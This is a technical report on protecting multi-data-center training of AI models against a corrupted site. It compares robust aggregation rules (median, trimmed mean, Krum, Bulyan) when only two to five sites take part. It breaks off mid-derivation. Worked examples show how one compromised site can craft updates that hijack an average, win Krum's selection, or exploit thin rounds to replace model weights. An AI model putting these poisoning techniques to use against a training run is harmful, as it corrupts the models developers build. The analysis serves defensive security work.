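# Byzantine-robust aggregation when only a few training sites participate

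## How do a few sites train one model, and what can one corrupted site do?

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for combining contributions from several computers when some may be faulty or controlled by an attacker. In machine learning, the contributions are usually proposed changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Distributed training normally averages these proposals. A robust method replaces the average with another function, such as a median, so that a minority of bad proposals has only a limited effect on the result.

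Researchers designed and tested most such methods for dozens of participants, but AI developers have begun to train single models across a handful of data centers. An attacker who takes over one of fifty participants controls 2 percent of the proposals. Taking over one of five data centers gives the attacker control of 20 percent, and taking over one of two gives control of half.

### Splitting the work between sites

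A language model learns from batches of text. For each batch, the training program measures the model's error and computes a gradient, a list with one entry per weight, each showing how the error would change if that weight changed. An optimizer then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

Data-parallel training divides each batch among sites. A site here means one data center, or one group of machines under common control, that contributes a single combined update. Every site holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the data. The sites then average their gradients and all apply the result, so the copies stay identical. This average equals the gradient of the whole batch if the shares are equal; otherwise, it must be weighted. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run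 over 23 sites in which each site receives a share of every batch in proportion to its computing capacity.

Pipeline parallelism, another way to divide the work, puts different layers of the model on different machines. Data-parallel sites all estimate the same quantity, so an outlier can stand out. In a pipeline, only one site computes the early layers, so an aggregation rule has nothing to compare its output with. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta runs data parallelism between buildings and keeps more demanding kinds of parallelism inside them, because gradient exchange can overlap with computation and so tolerates slower links. It also reports that for mixture-of-experts models, which route each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, a pipeline between buildings becomes the better choice as the number of subnetworks grows. Data parallelism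 between sites is therefore common, but a developer could have good reasons to use a pipeline instead.

Exchanging gradients at every step takes a lot of bandwidth. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to exchange much less. Each site starts from the same shared weights θ and trains alone on its own data for H steps, with an ordinary "inner" optimizer. Site i ends up with its own weights θᵢ and reports the difference, which is called an outer gradient:

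Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

The old weights come first in the subtraction so that the result behaves like a gradient, pointing away from the direction in which the site moved. The sites average their outer gradients,

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

and a second, "outer" optimizer applies Δ to the shared weights. In the simplest version it subtracts Δ from θ, which leaves the plain average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' movement. All sites then copy the new shared weights and begin another H steps. With H = 1 and plain gradient descent as the inner optimizer, the procedure reduces to ordinary data parallelism.

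In Douillard and colleagues' main experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50.

An "update" is either a gradient or an outer gradient, both of which are vectors with one entry per weight. An aggregation rule is the function that turns the sites' updates into the single update applied to the model, and the aggregator is the machine or group of machines that runs it.

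### How far multi-site training has come

Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers, using data parallelism between large blocks of tightly linked chips, according to *Gemini* (2023). *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) describes the same approach for the later model, with several blocks of 8,960 chips each. Epoch AI adds that the data centers in that run were nearby buildings. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and then, according to Li and colleagues, spread Llama 4 over more than 100,000 GPUs in several. Its newer Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, links hundreds of thousands of GPUs across multiple buildings. The first phase of the cluster trained Muse Wonder, Meta's frontier model family, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026).

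Training across longer distances is less well documented. Epoch AI mentions a test in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta by dedicated fiber so that they can share one training job, but its announcement, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, describes the link's purpose and doesn't name a finished training run.

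Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026, is the furthest published departure from exchanging gradients at every step. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional method, as a serious large-scale effort would. The experiment shows that a few distant sites can train one model over fairly ordinary links, but the best-documented frontier runs connect buildings that belong to a single company and exchange gradients at every step.

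### Learners, the syncer and the quorum

Decoupled DiLoCo has a recognizable aggregator and an explicit rule for how many participants each round needs.

The system divides the available chips into "learners". Each learner holds a copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data without waiting for the others. A central "syncer" keeps the official copy of the weights. It runs on ordinary processors because it only combines vectors and applies the outer optimizer. To spread out network traffic, Douillard, Rush and colleagues split the model into 24 fragments and synchronize one per step, so each fragment is synchronized every 24 steps. The syncer collects that fragment's weights from the learners that have reported in, computes their outer gradients, merges them (giving more weight to learners that report having processed more data) and sends the updated fragment back.

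The syncer proceeds once a quorum of K learners has reported, with K = 1 by default. If there is time to spare before the result is due, it holds the round open for a short "grace window" so slower learners can join. A learner that misses the round has no influence on it.

This design sensibly keeps expensive chips busy, but it makes the number of participants vary from round to round. In one test the team mixed two generations of chips, so the learners ran at different speeds. With K = 1 and no grace window, the syncer usually had only one learner's contribution at a time, and the average score on text benchmarks was 51.4, against 55.3 with the grace window on. No aggregation rule can make a round with one learner robust, because there is no other update to compare with. Protecting against a bad learner would require setting K high enough for the rule to work and accepting that some rounds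 would wait.

The team tested resilience by simulating chips that failed at random. When a chip failed, its group of chips dropped out and returned after a random delay. Some tests also varied the learners' speed. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing once a year on average, eight learners kept 88 percent of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that can shrink when chips fail and grow again when they return. In all of these tests, a failed learner was absent, slow or somewhat out of date, and anything it sent was a genuine result of training. The experiments did not test a learner that stays online, reports on time and sends something harmful.

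### What one site can do to an average

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. The name comes from a puzzle about generals of a Byzantine army who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. Researchers usually assume the worst case, in which a Byzantine site may know what the other sites send before it chooses its own message. The number of sites taking part in a round is n, and the number of Byzantine sites that the aggregation rule must withstand is f. With two to five sites, f will mostly be 1.

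Suppose that n = 3 and f = 1, and that the model has just two weights. Site A sends the update (2, 1) and site B sends (4, 1). Their average is (3, 1). Site C is Byzantine and wants the model to move in exactly the opposite direction, so it wants the overall average to be (−3, −1). It multiplies that target by three, subtracts what A and B sent, and gets (−15, −5). The aggregator computes

((2, 1) + (4, 1) + (−15, −5)) / 3 = (−3, −1)

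and applies the attacker's choice. Nothing depends on these particular numbers. For any target v and any number of sites, the Byzantine site sends n·v minus the sum of the honest updates, and the average comes out as v. Weighting the sites differently only changes the arithmetic, as long as the Byzantine site has some weight. The attacker does not even need to see the honest updates if it only wants to do damage, because a large enough vector will swamp them.

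The update (−15, −5) looks suspicious next to (2, 1) and (4, 1), but a patient attacker could aim for a smaller shift. To move the average of n updates by δ from the honest average, a single Byzantine site must send the honest average plus nδ. With fifty sites, its update must lie fifty times as far from the honest average as the shift it causes, compared with three times as far with three sites and twice as far with two. A smaller group therefore gives the attacker more weight in the average and makes a given shift easier to hide in the ordinary variation between sites.

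The consequences depend on the optimizer applied after averaging. If the sites exchange gradients and then apply AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, an enormous gradient produces only a limited step, because AdamW rescales each entry by a running estimate of its typical magnitude. DiLoCo's outer optimizer doesn't rescale entries this way. It moves the shared weights in proportion to the averaged outer gradient, plus a momentum term that a participating site can work out from earlier rounds. A site that controls the average can therefore set the new weights to any values it chooses, including those of a model it prepared elsewhere.

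For most of the model, Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths of the outer gradients and their directions separately, then multiplies the results, instead of taking a plain average. Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed this to keep the outer optimizer's settings stable as the number of learners changes, and it only partly limits an attacker. If three learners have equal weight and the two honest ones have outer gradients at right angles to each other, the Byzantine learner can turn the merged direction by at most 45 degrees. But the merged length is still an ordinary average, so the attacker can make the step arbitrarily long. It can also escape the limit on direction by overstating how much data it has processed, which raises its weight.

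Accidental faults can have similar effects. Chips occasionally return wrong numbers without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the Gemini Team automatically repeated about 0.25 percent of training steps because their measurements looked suspicious. Of those repeats, 6 percent involved real hardware corruption, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps. The team found the faulty chips by repeating the computation and comparing checksums from each device. This works well for broken chips, but a compromised site could report whatever checksum would pass.

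### Three places to attack

So far the attacker has been inside a site. It could also sit elsewhere, and the defenses differ accordingly.

A link attacker can read and alter traffic between sites but holds no site's keys. If messages are unprotected, this attacker can replace one site's update in transit and do everything that site C did in the example. Even with protection, it can delay or drop traffic, which may let it decide whose update counts in a given round when the quorum is one.

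An attacker inside a site may be a malicious employee or an outsider who has taken over the machines that prepare the site's update. Either one has the site's valid keys, so its messages pass authentication even though their content is wrong. Robust aggregation rules address this adversary. An insider may also have ways to bypass the aggregation rule. For example, when a learner in Decoupled DiLoCo restarts after a long failure, it copies the weights and optimizer state of a healthy peer, and a compromised peer could send arbitrary values instead.

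An attacker who controls the aggregator can ignore the aggregation rule and send out any weights, so the choice of rule no longer matters. Many systems have no single aggregator machine to guard. Epoch AI, for example, assumes a ring arrangement for its 23 sites. In a standard ring, each site adds its own numbers to a running total and passes the total to a neighbor, so every site is part of the aggregator. One compromised site can then falsify the others' contributions as well as its own. Most robust rules also require each site's update as a separate input, and a running total does not preserve the separate updates.

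Three cryptographic tools are common in this setting. A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key can recompute the tag to check that the message is genuine and unaltered. A digital signature serves the same purpose with a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Both tools address tampering on the link. Remote attestation addresses what is running inside the site, using a report signed by a machine's hardware about the software the machine has loaded. A distant party can check this report before accepting the machine's output.

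### What counts as one participant

A data center may contain a hundred thousand chips, so why should it send only one update? Three sites could each send a hundred updates, computed on different slices of data, which would give the aggregator three hundred vectors to compare. That looks much closer to the conditions for which researchers designed robust aggregation rules.

The extra votes do not help if an attacker has taken over the whole site. The attacker then writes all hundred of that site's updates, and the Byzantine share is 100 out of 300, the same third as before. So n should be the number of parts an attacker would have to break into separately. One break-in can compromise all the chips that share an administrator, a set of credentials or a software image, so those chips count as one.

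Splitting can even make matters worse when the sites differ in size. The 12-billion-parameter run of Decoupled DiLoCo had eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. If the learners in each region shared an operator who could be compromised, the run would have had four participants, and the western one would have held three of the eight votes. Giving each region one vote would have reduced the western participant's share from 37.5 percent to 25 percent, but the western learners' honest work would also have counted for less.

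The same test can lower n for systems that look widely distributed. The Gemini Team explains that a single program coordinated all the accelerators in the Gemini 2.5 run, across all the data centers, which made faults much easier to trace. Against an attacker who could take over that program, the whole run counts as one participant. The buildings of Meta's Prometheus also operate as a single machine, and whether they count as one site or several depends on how separately Meta administers them.

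A robust rule inside a site can still be useful when only some of the site's machines are bad. Suppose a site has a hundred groups of machines, and five have been tampered with or have faulty chips. The site can combine the hundred internal updates with a robust rule and send out a result close to what the ninety-five honest groups would have produced. The other sites then receive an honest update from a partly compromised site, which need not count as one of the f corrupted sites allowed. This works only while the machines that run the internal rule and hold the site's keys remain under honest control.

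## Which robust rules still work with two, three, four or five sites?

Robust rules compare updates with one another, so each rule needs a minimum number of updates. Six rules recur in the literature: the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. An operator with fifty sites can use any of them, but with five or fewer, some rules have nothing left to average, some become equivalent to one another, and whether Krum still works depends on which definition the operator follows.

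Most of these rules take f, the number of Byzantine sites to tolerate, as a setting. The operator has to choose f without knowing the true number, and the guarantee holds only if there are at most f Byzantine sites.

### How each rule works

The coordinate-wise median treats each weight in the model separately. The aggregator sorts the n values that the sites propose for a weight and takes the middle one. If n is even, it usually averages the two middle values. As long as more than half of the sites are honest, the result lies between the lowest and highest honest values, because there are too few Byzantine values to fill the sorted list from one end to the middle.

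For the trimmed mean, the aggregator takes the same sorted list, discards the f smallest and f largest values, and averages the remaining n − 2f. A Byzantine value can survive the trimming only if it lies between two honest values or equals one of them.

The geometric median treats each whole update as a point in space, with one dimension per model weight, and finds the point whose total distance to the n updates is smallest. No simple formula gives this point, so software approximates it. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) describe one way to do this, the smoothed Weiszfeld method, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The method starts from a guess and averages the updates, giving each a weight inversely proportional to its distance from the guess. This average becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess settles. The smoothing prevents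 a division by zero when a guess lands on one of the updates. Because the distances are not squared, every update pulls on the result with the same force from any distance, so a few distant updates cannot outweigh the rest. Minimizing the total squared distance would give the plain average, which moves further the further away an outlier lies.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, which returns one of the submitted updates unchanged. The aggregator scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. It returns the update with the lowest score and breaks ties in favor of the site with the smallest identifying number.

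Blanchard and colleagues show that choosing the update with the lowest total squared distance to all the others tolerates one Byzantine site but not two. With two, one attacker can send an enormous vector that drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other can send a vector at that new average. The second attacker's update then has the lowest total squared distance and is selected. Scoring each update only against its nearest neighbors removes the enormous vector's influence.

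Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, until m updates have been chosen, as long as n − m is greater than 2f + 2. With f = 1, choosing even two updates this way takes seven sites. Later versions compute the scores once and average the m lowest-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, allow m up to n − f, the number of sites assumed honest.

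El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed Bulyan to fix a weakness in rules that judge updates by their overall distance. Honest updates differ a little in every weight, and over millions of weights these small differences add up to a large distance. An attacker can put that whole distance into a single weight and still look ordinary. Bulyan works in two stages:

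1. The aggregator uses another rule, such as Krum, to select one update, sets it aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has selected n − 2f of them.
2. For each weight, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

El Mhamdi and colleagues require n to be at least 4f + 3. The selected set then contains at least 2f + 3 updates, of which at most f are Byzantine, and the final average covers at least three values per weight. Protecting against one Byzantine site therefore takes seven sites, and protecting against two takes eleven.

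### An example with five sites

Suppose n = 5, f = 1, and the model again has two weights. Four honest sites send A = (2, 1), B = (4, 1), C = (3, 2) and D = (5, 4). Ideally, the aggregator would recover their average, (3.5, 2). Site E is Byzantine and sends (−15, −5), the same vector that dominated the three-site average earlier.

To compute the median, the aggregator sorts the first coordinates into −15, 2, 3, 4, 5 and takes the middle value, 3. The sorted second coordinates are −5, 1, 1, 2, 4, so it takes 1. The result is (3, 1), which no site sent.

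The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest value in each list and averages the rest. The remaining values are 2, 3 and 4 in the first list, which average 3, and 1, 1 and 2 in the second, which average about 1.33, so the result is (3, 1.33).

Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the nearest n − f − 2 = 2 other updates. Site C is at a squared distance of 2 from both A and B, so its score is 4. A and B each score 2 + 4 = 6, D scores 8 + 10 = 18, and E scores 698. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, which is C's, (3, 2).

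All three rules ignored an absurd vector, which is the easy case. If E knows the honest updates and the rule, it can send (3, 0.1) instead. This point is close to A and B, at a squared distance of 1.81 from each, so E scores 3.62. A and B now score 3.81 and C still scores 4, so Krum returns E's vector.

| Rule | Result when E sends (−15, −5) | Distance from honest average | Result when E sends (3, 0.1) | Distance from honest average |
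|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.2, 0.6) | 3.96 | (3.4, 1.62) | 0.39 |
| Median | (3, 1) | 1.12 | (3, 1) | 1.12 |
| Trimmed mean | (3, 1.33) | 0.83 | (3.33, 1.33) | 0.69 |
| Krum | (3, 2) | 0.50 | (3, 0.1) | 1.96 |

Krum does best against the crude attack and worst against the careful one, where even the plain average comes closer. The plain average is still unsafe, because an attacker facing it would send something else. The comparison shows that a robust rule limits how far the result can move but may not exclude the attacker.

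Multi-Krum with m = 4 behaves similarly. It averages A, B, C and D under the crude attack and recovers (3.5, 2) exactly, but under the careful attack it drops D, an honest site with an unusual update, and keeps E.

### Which rules are usable at each count

The table below covers two to five sites with one Byzantine site, and five sites with two Byzantine sites. "Defined" means the formula gives a result that depends on comparing the updates. "Undefined" means it gives no result, or a result that depends on something arbitrary, such as how the sites are numbered. Krum has two rows because researchers have used two definitions. The Multi-Krum row uses the revised definition with m = n − f.

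| Rule | (2,1) | (3,1) | (4,1) | (5,1) | (5,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Identical to plain average | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Trimmed mean | Undefined | Identical to median | Identical to median | Defined | Identical to median |
| Geometric median | Undefined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Krum (2017) | Undefined | Undefined | Defined, outside its theorem | Defined | Defined, but gives no protection |
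| Krum (revised) | Undefined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Multi-Krum | Undefined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Bulyan | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Defined, outside its theorem | Undefined |

With two sites, none of the rules in the table offers any protection, because if the sites disagree, there is no way to tell from the updates alone which one is honest. The median of two values is their average, and the trimmed mean discards both. The geometric median has no unique answer, since every point on the line between the two updates has the same total distance to them.

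With three sites, the trimmed mean removes the lowest and highest values and leaves the median. With four, it averages the two middle values, which again gives the median. With five sites and f = 2, only the median remains. The two rules are identical in these settings, so an operator gains nothing by comparing them. They differ here only with five sites and one attacker. A small exception is that Karimireddy and colleagues define the median as a value that one of the sites sent, so with four sites their rule returns one of the two middle values instead of averaging them.

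*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and the revised Krum all keep the error within a fixed multiple of the spread among honest updates whenever n is greater than 2f. All the settings in the table except (2,1) meet that condition, but it is only a minimum requirement. With three sites, an attacker can make the median equal the lower of the two honest values for any weight by sending a very low value, or the higher by sending a very high one. It can choose separately for each weight, so if the honest updates are (2, 1) and (4, 3), it can produce (2, 3), which neither honest site proposed.

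El Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem does not cover Bulyan at (5,1), but the formula still gives a result. It selects three updates and keeps the single value closest to their median, which is the median itself. At most one of the three is Byzantine, so the result stays between honest values. But this discards two sites' updates, and an operator has little reason to prefer the median of three to the median of all five.

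Multi-Krum's default settings also make little sense for small groups. The documentation of one software library, Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum*, gives n − f − 2 as the default number of updates to select, which is two at (5,1), one at (4,1) and zero at (3,1).

Minimum diameter averaging is usually impractical, but it takes little computation with five or fewer sites. The aggregator examines every possible group of n − f updates, finds the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. With five sites, there are five groups to check for f = 1 and ten for f = 2. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who call this rule Brute, calculate that 57 sites with f = 27 would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups. Checking a billion groups per second would take more than five months for a single round. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani,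 Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for the rule whenever n is greater than 2f. With three sites, it averages the two closest updates, as Multi-Krum does.

### The two definitions of Krum

Two published results give different minimum numbers of sites for Krum, and both can be right because they describe slightly different functions. With n sites and f attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' theorem requires n to be at least 2f + 3, which means five sites for one attacker. Bareilles and colleagues prove that Krum has a finite robustness coefficient (a ceiling on its squared error relative to the honest spread) whenever n is greater than 2f, which allows three.

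The 2017 Krum score covers the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. Bareilles and colleagues add up distances to the n − f nearest updates, including the update itself at distance zero, so their score covers n − f − 1 others. The formulas therefore differ, although Bareilles and colleagues remark that the two rules are the same. Farhadkhani and colleagues had already made this change, explaining that discarding the f farthest updates instead of f + 1 raises the number of attackers Krum can tolerate to just under half. Allouah and colleagues also call their version a slight adaptation. The condition n > 2f therefore applies to the revised rule, and an operator cannot rely on it when using software that implements the 2017 rule.

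With three sites, one neighbor more or less decides whether the rule works, though it hardly matters with dozens. The 2017 score has 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbors to add up, so every site scores zero and the tie-break returns the update from the lowest-numbered site. The attacker has complete control if that site is Byzantine and no influence if it is honest. The revised score uses one neighbor. With A = (2, 1), B = (4, 1) and E = (−15, −5), sites A and B both score 4 and E scores 325, so the rule returns A's or B's update.

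This protection is limited because the two closest updates always tie for the lowest score, and E can join that pair by sending an update closer to A's than B's is. If E sends (0.1, 1), its squared distance to A is 3.61, compared with 4 between A and B. The revised Krum then returns either A's update or E's, depending on the numbering. Multi-Krum with m = 2 averages the two and returns (1.05, 1), although the honest average is (3, 1). The median returns (2, 1), which is A's honest update.

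At four sites with one attacker, the 2017 score uses one neighbor and the revised score uses two. With A, B, C and the crude version of E, the 2017 definition gives A, B and C a score of 2 each, so the numbering again breaks the tie. Under the revised definition, the second neighbor raises C's score to 4 and those of A and B to 6, so C wins because it lies between the other two.

The 2017 theorem does not cover four sites, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their condition was the best possible. Even so, a single attacker can't drag the result arbitrarily far. The two honest updates closest together each have a score no higher than the squared distance between them, so the winner's score is no higher either. If the attacker wins, its nearest neighbor must be honest, because there is no second attacker. The result is then no farther from an honest update than those two honest updates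 are from each other. This limits the error in one round, which is weaker than the theorem's convergence guarantee.

The argument fails once there are two attackers. With five sites and f = 2, the 2017 score again uses one neighbor. Two Byzantine sites can send identical vectors, however far from the honest updates, and both will score zero. Unless two honest updates are also identical, the rule will select an attacker's vector. The revised score uses two neighbors, so an attacker's vector must also be close to at least one honest update to score well.

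### Why bucketing has no room

Most robust rules work less well when honest sites hold different data, because an unusual honest update looks much like an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing to reduce this problem. In each round, the aggregator randomly shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of up to s, averages each group and passes the averages to a robust rule. Averages of several honest updates resemble one another more than the individual updates do, which makes robust aggregation easier.

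The drawback is that one Byzantine update corrupts its whole group. Allouah and colleagues note that in the worst case every Byzantine update lands in a different group, which multiplies the Byzantine fraction by the group size s. For n sites, f of them Byzantine, they give n/(2f), rounded down, as the largest group size that leaves a worst-case guarantee. With fifty sites and one attacker, that allows groups of up to 25.

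With three sites and one attacker, or five sites and two attackers, the formula limits the group size to one, so there is no grouping. With four sites and one attacker, it allows groups of two, but the attacker corrupts one of the two groups, so the rule receives one good input and one bad one. The group size must therefore be strictly smaller than n/(2f).

Five sites with one attacker is the only setting here that permits any grouping. It produces two pairs and a single site, so the rule receives three inputs, one of them corrupted, and the Byzantine share rises from 20 percent to 33 percent. In four rounds out of five, on average, the attacker lands in a pair and cancels its honest partner's contribution, leaving one honest pair and one honest site on its own. For any model weight, the attacker can then push the median to the lone site's value, which has not benefited from averaging. Krum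 can't use even this grouping under Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem, which requires the Byzantine fraction to stay below one quarter after bucketing.

Nearest neighbor mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed as an alternative, keeps the number of inputs the same. The aggregator replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. With A = (2, 1), B = (4, 1) and E = (−15, −5), A and B both become (3, 1) and E becomes (−6.5, −2). The median is then (3, 1), which equals the average of the honest updates. The careful attacker that sends (0.1, 1) can still interfere, because E becomes A's nearest neighbor.

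### When a site does not report

All of these conditions apply to the sites that report in a given round. If only four of five sites report, the run counts as a four-site run for that round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) distinguishes the Byzantine fraction in the whole population from the fraction among those present, and calls a round "thin" when few participants take part. The paper studies networks of satellites and ground stations, where participants come and go, but the distinction matters more for a handful of data centers because each absence changes the fraction so much.

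Losing one honest site has quite different effects depending on the starting point:

- From (5,1) to (4,1), the trimmed mean turns into the median, and the 2017 Krum loses its theorem.
- From (4,1) to (3,1), the median still works, but the 2017 Krum returns whichever site has the smallest number.
- From (3,1) to (2,1), no rule offers protection.
- From (5,2) to (4,2), half of the remaining sites are Byzantine, and again no rule offers protection.

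Brief absences add up over a long run. Suppose a run has one Byzantine site that is always present and two honest sites that each independently miss 1 percent of rounds. An honest site will be missing from about 2 percent of rounds, and the chance of at least one such round in 100 is about 87 percent. Maric and Abbas stress that a thin round does not automatically ruin the model, but they also describe attackers who wait for thin rounds. With an outer optimizer like DiLoCo's, an attacker who controls the average for one round can replace the model's weights. An attacker who has compromised one site and can also block traffic on a link could cause a thin round instead of waiting for one.

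An aggregator can handle a missing update by substituting a value for it. Blanchard and colleagues' aggregator acts as if a silent site had sent a vector of zeros. This keeps n constant, but the zeros carry no information from an honest site. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) treats any machine that sends nothing as Byzantine. By that definition, five sites with one attacker and one silent honest site have two faults, so the operator should have planned for f = 2.

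In the earlier example, if D is absent and E sends (−15, −5), the trimmed mean of the four updates received is (2.5, 1). If zeros replace D's update, the trimmed mean of the five is about (1.67, 0.67). The step shrinks because trimming removes E's more extreme values and keeps the zeros.

The aggregator can instead adjust its settings to the number of sites present, as Maric and Abbas recommend for the trimmed mean. The adjusted settings must still tolerate the planned number of attackers. With two sites reporting, trimming one value from each end leaves nothing to average. If the software then trims no values, it computes the plain average without reporting the change.

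The safest response is to delay or skip a round until enough participants have reported, which Maric and Abbas suggest. With one attacker, the median needs a quorum of three, and the 2017 version of Krum would need five. The default quorum in Decoupled DiLoCo is one.

If the server waits for reports, a Byzantine site can stall the run by staying silent. To be sure of getting 2f + 1 reports even when f sites never answer, a run needs at least 3f + 1 sites, which is four for one attacker. With three sites, a single silent site stops the run until the operator restores it or continues with two. The operator may not be able to tell whether the silent site is the compromised one or an honest one that an attacker has cut off. In the second case, continuing means averaging one honest update with the attacker's.

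## How much protection is possible in principle?

No aggregation rule can protect a run with two sites, however cleverly its designer chooses the formula. Suppose site A sends the update a, site B sends a different update b, and one of the two sites is Byzantine. If A is honest, the aggregator should return a. If B is honest, it should return b. In both cases it receives the same vectors from the same sites, so it must return the same output, c. A detour through c cannot be shorter than the straight line from a to b:

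‖a − c‖ + ‖c − b‖ ≥ ‖a − b‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. At least one of the distances on the left is at least half of ‖a − b‖, so in one of the two cases the output is at least that far from the honest update. The attacker can make ‖a − b‖ as large as it likes. Picking a site by coin toss does not help, because the same inequality holds for the average distances.

Records of earlier rounds may help identify a compromised site, for instance if its updates suddenly change. But interpreting such a change requires an assumption about how honest updates behave, and an attacker that has controlled the site since the first round does not need to make any sudden change.

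Two sites are still enough to detect a problem. If both compute an update from the same batch using deterministic software, any difference proves that at least one of them has failed or cheated. The aggregator cannot tell from the difference which site caused it. It can stop the run or return to an earlier copy of the model, but this lets a Byzantine site halt training whenever it chooses. If a third site repeated the same computation, the aggregator could identify a single faulty site by majority vote.

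In ordinary data-parallel training, the sites work on different data, so updates from honest sites always differ. The operator can only flag unusually large differences, and an attacker can stay just below the threshold.

Four sites with two attackers face the same problem, because two sites may send *a* and the other two *b*, and the aggregator cannot tell which pair is honest. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al.) therefore assumes that fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine.

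### A limit for every rule

Once honest sites are in the majority, a rule can keep its error within some multiple of their disagreement. The robustness coefficient, κ, measures how large that multiple must be. Let x̄ be the average of the n − f honest updates. The honest spread is the mean squared distance of those updates from x̄, and

κ = the largest possible value of ‖output − x̄‖² / (honest spread)

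over all possible sets of n updates and all choices of which n − f are honest. If the ratio only approaches a value without reaching it, that value counts. Allouah and colleagues used the term for any valid ceiling on the ratio. Bareilles and colleagues reserve it for the lowest ceiling, so that each rule has exactly one coefficient, and that is the meaning used here.

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). To see why, suppose a model has a single weight, n − f sites send 0, and the other f send 1. The sites that sent 0 may all be honest. Their spread is then zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient must return 0.

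But f of the sites that sent 0 may instead be attackers copying an honest value. In that case the honest sites are the n − 2f others that sent 0 and the f that sent 1. Their average is f/(n − f) and their spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The output is still 0, so the squared error divided by the spread is

[f/(n − f)]² / [f(n − 2f)/(n − f)²] = f/(n − 2f)

The argument does not require the n − f values to agree exactly. If they were only very close to 0, the output would also have to be very close to 0, and the ratio would be almost the same.

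The table gives this limit for small groups and, for comparison, for fifty sites. The last column shows the square root of the limit, which is a distance. A value of 1 means that an attacker can push the output as far from the honest average as a typical honest update is.

| Sites and attackers (n, f) | Smallest possible κ | Worst error, relative to the root of the honest spread |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | No finite value | Unlimited |
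| (3,1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| (4,1) | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| (4,2) | No finite value | Unlimited |
| (5,1) | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| (5,2) | 2 | 1.41 |
| (50,1) | 1/48 | 0.14 |

With one attacker among three sites, the two honest updates are equally far from their average, and the attacker can move the output by that same distance. The operator's guarantee on distance is therefore no better than if it followed one honest site and ignored the other. Planning for two attackers among five sites gives an even weaker guarantee.

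### The trimmed mean reaches the limit

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Robust Distributed Learning* that they knew of no rule that attains this limit. Bareilles and colleagues list the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the median as an open problem. The short derivation below, for one attacker, was done for this report and not taken from those papers, but a reader can check each step by hand.

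Consider one weight of the model. The n − 1 honest values have mean μ, variance s² and lowest value h_min.

1. Suppose the attacker sends a value above all the honest ones. The trimmed mean discards that value and h_min, then averages the remaining n − 2 honest values. These add up to (n − 1)μ − h_min, so the result is μ + (μ − h_min)/(n − 2).
2. The attacker cannot push the result any higher, because lowering one input never raises a trimmed mean. By the same reasoning, the largest downward shift is (h_max − μ)/(n − 2), where h_max is the highest honest value.
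3. Samuelson's inequality limits how far one number in a group can lie from the group's mean. Let d be the deviation of one of m numbers. Deviations add up to zero, so the other m − 1 add up to −d, and their squares must total at least d²/(m − 1). All m squares together total ms², so d² + d²/(m − 1) ≤ ms², which simplifies to d² ≤ (m − 1)s².
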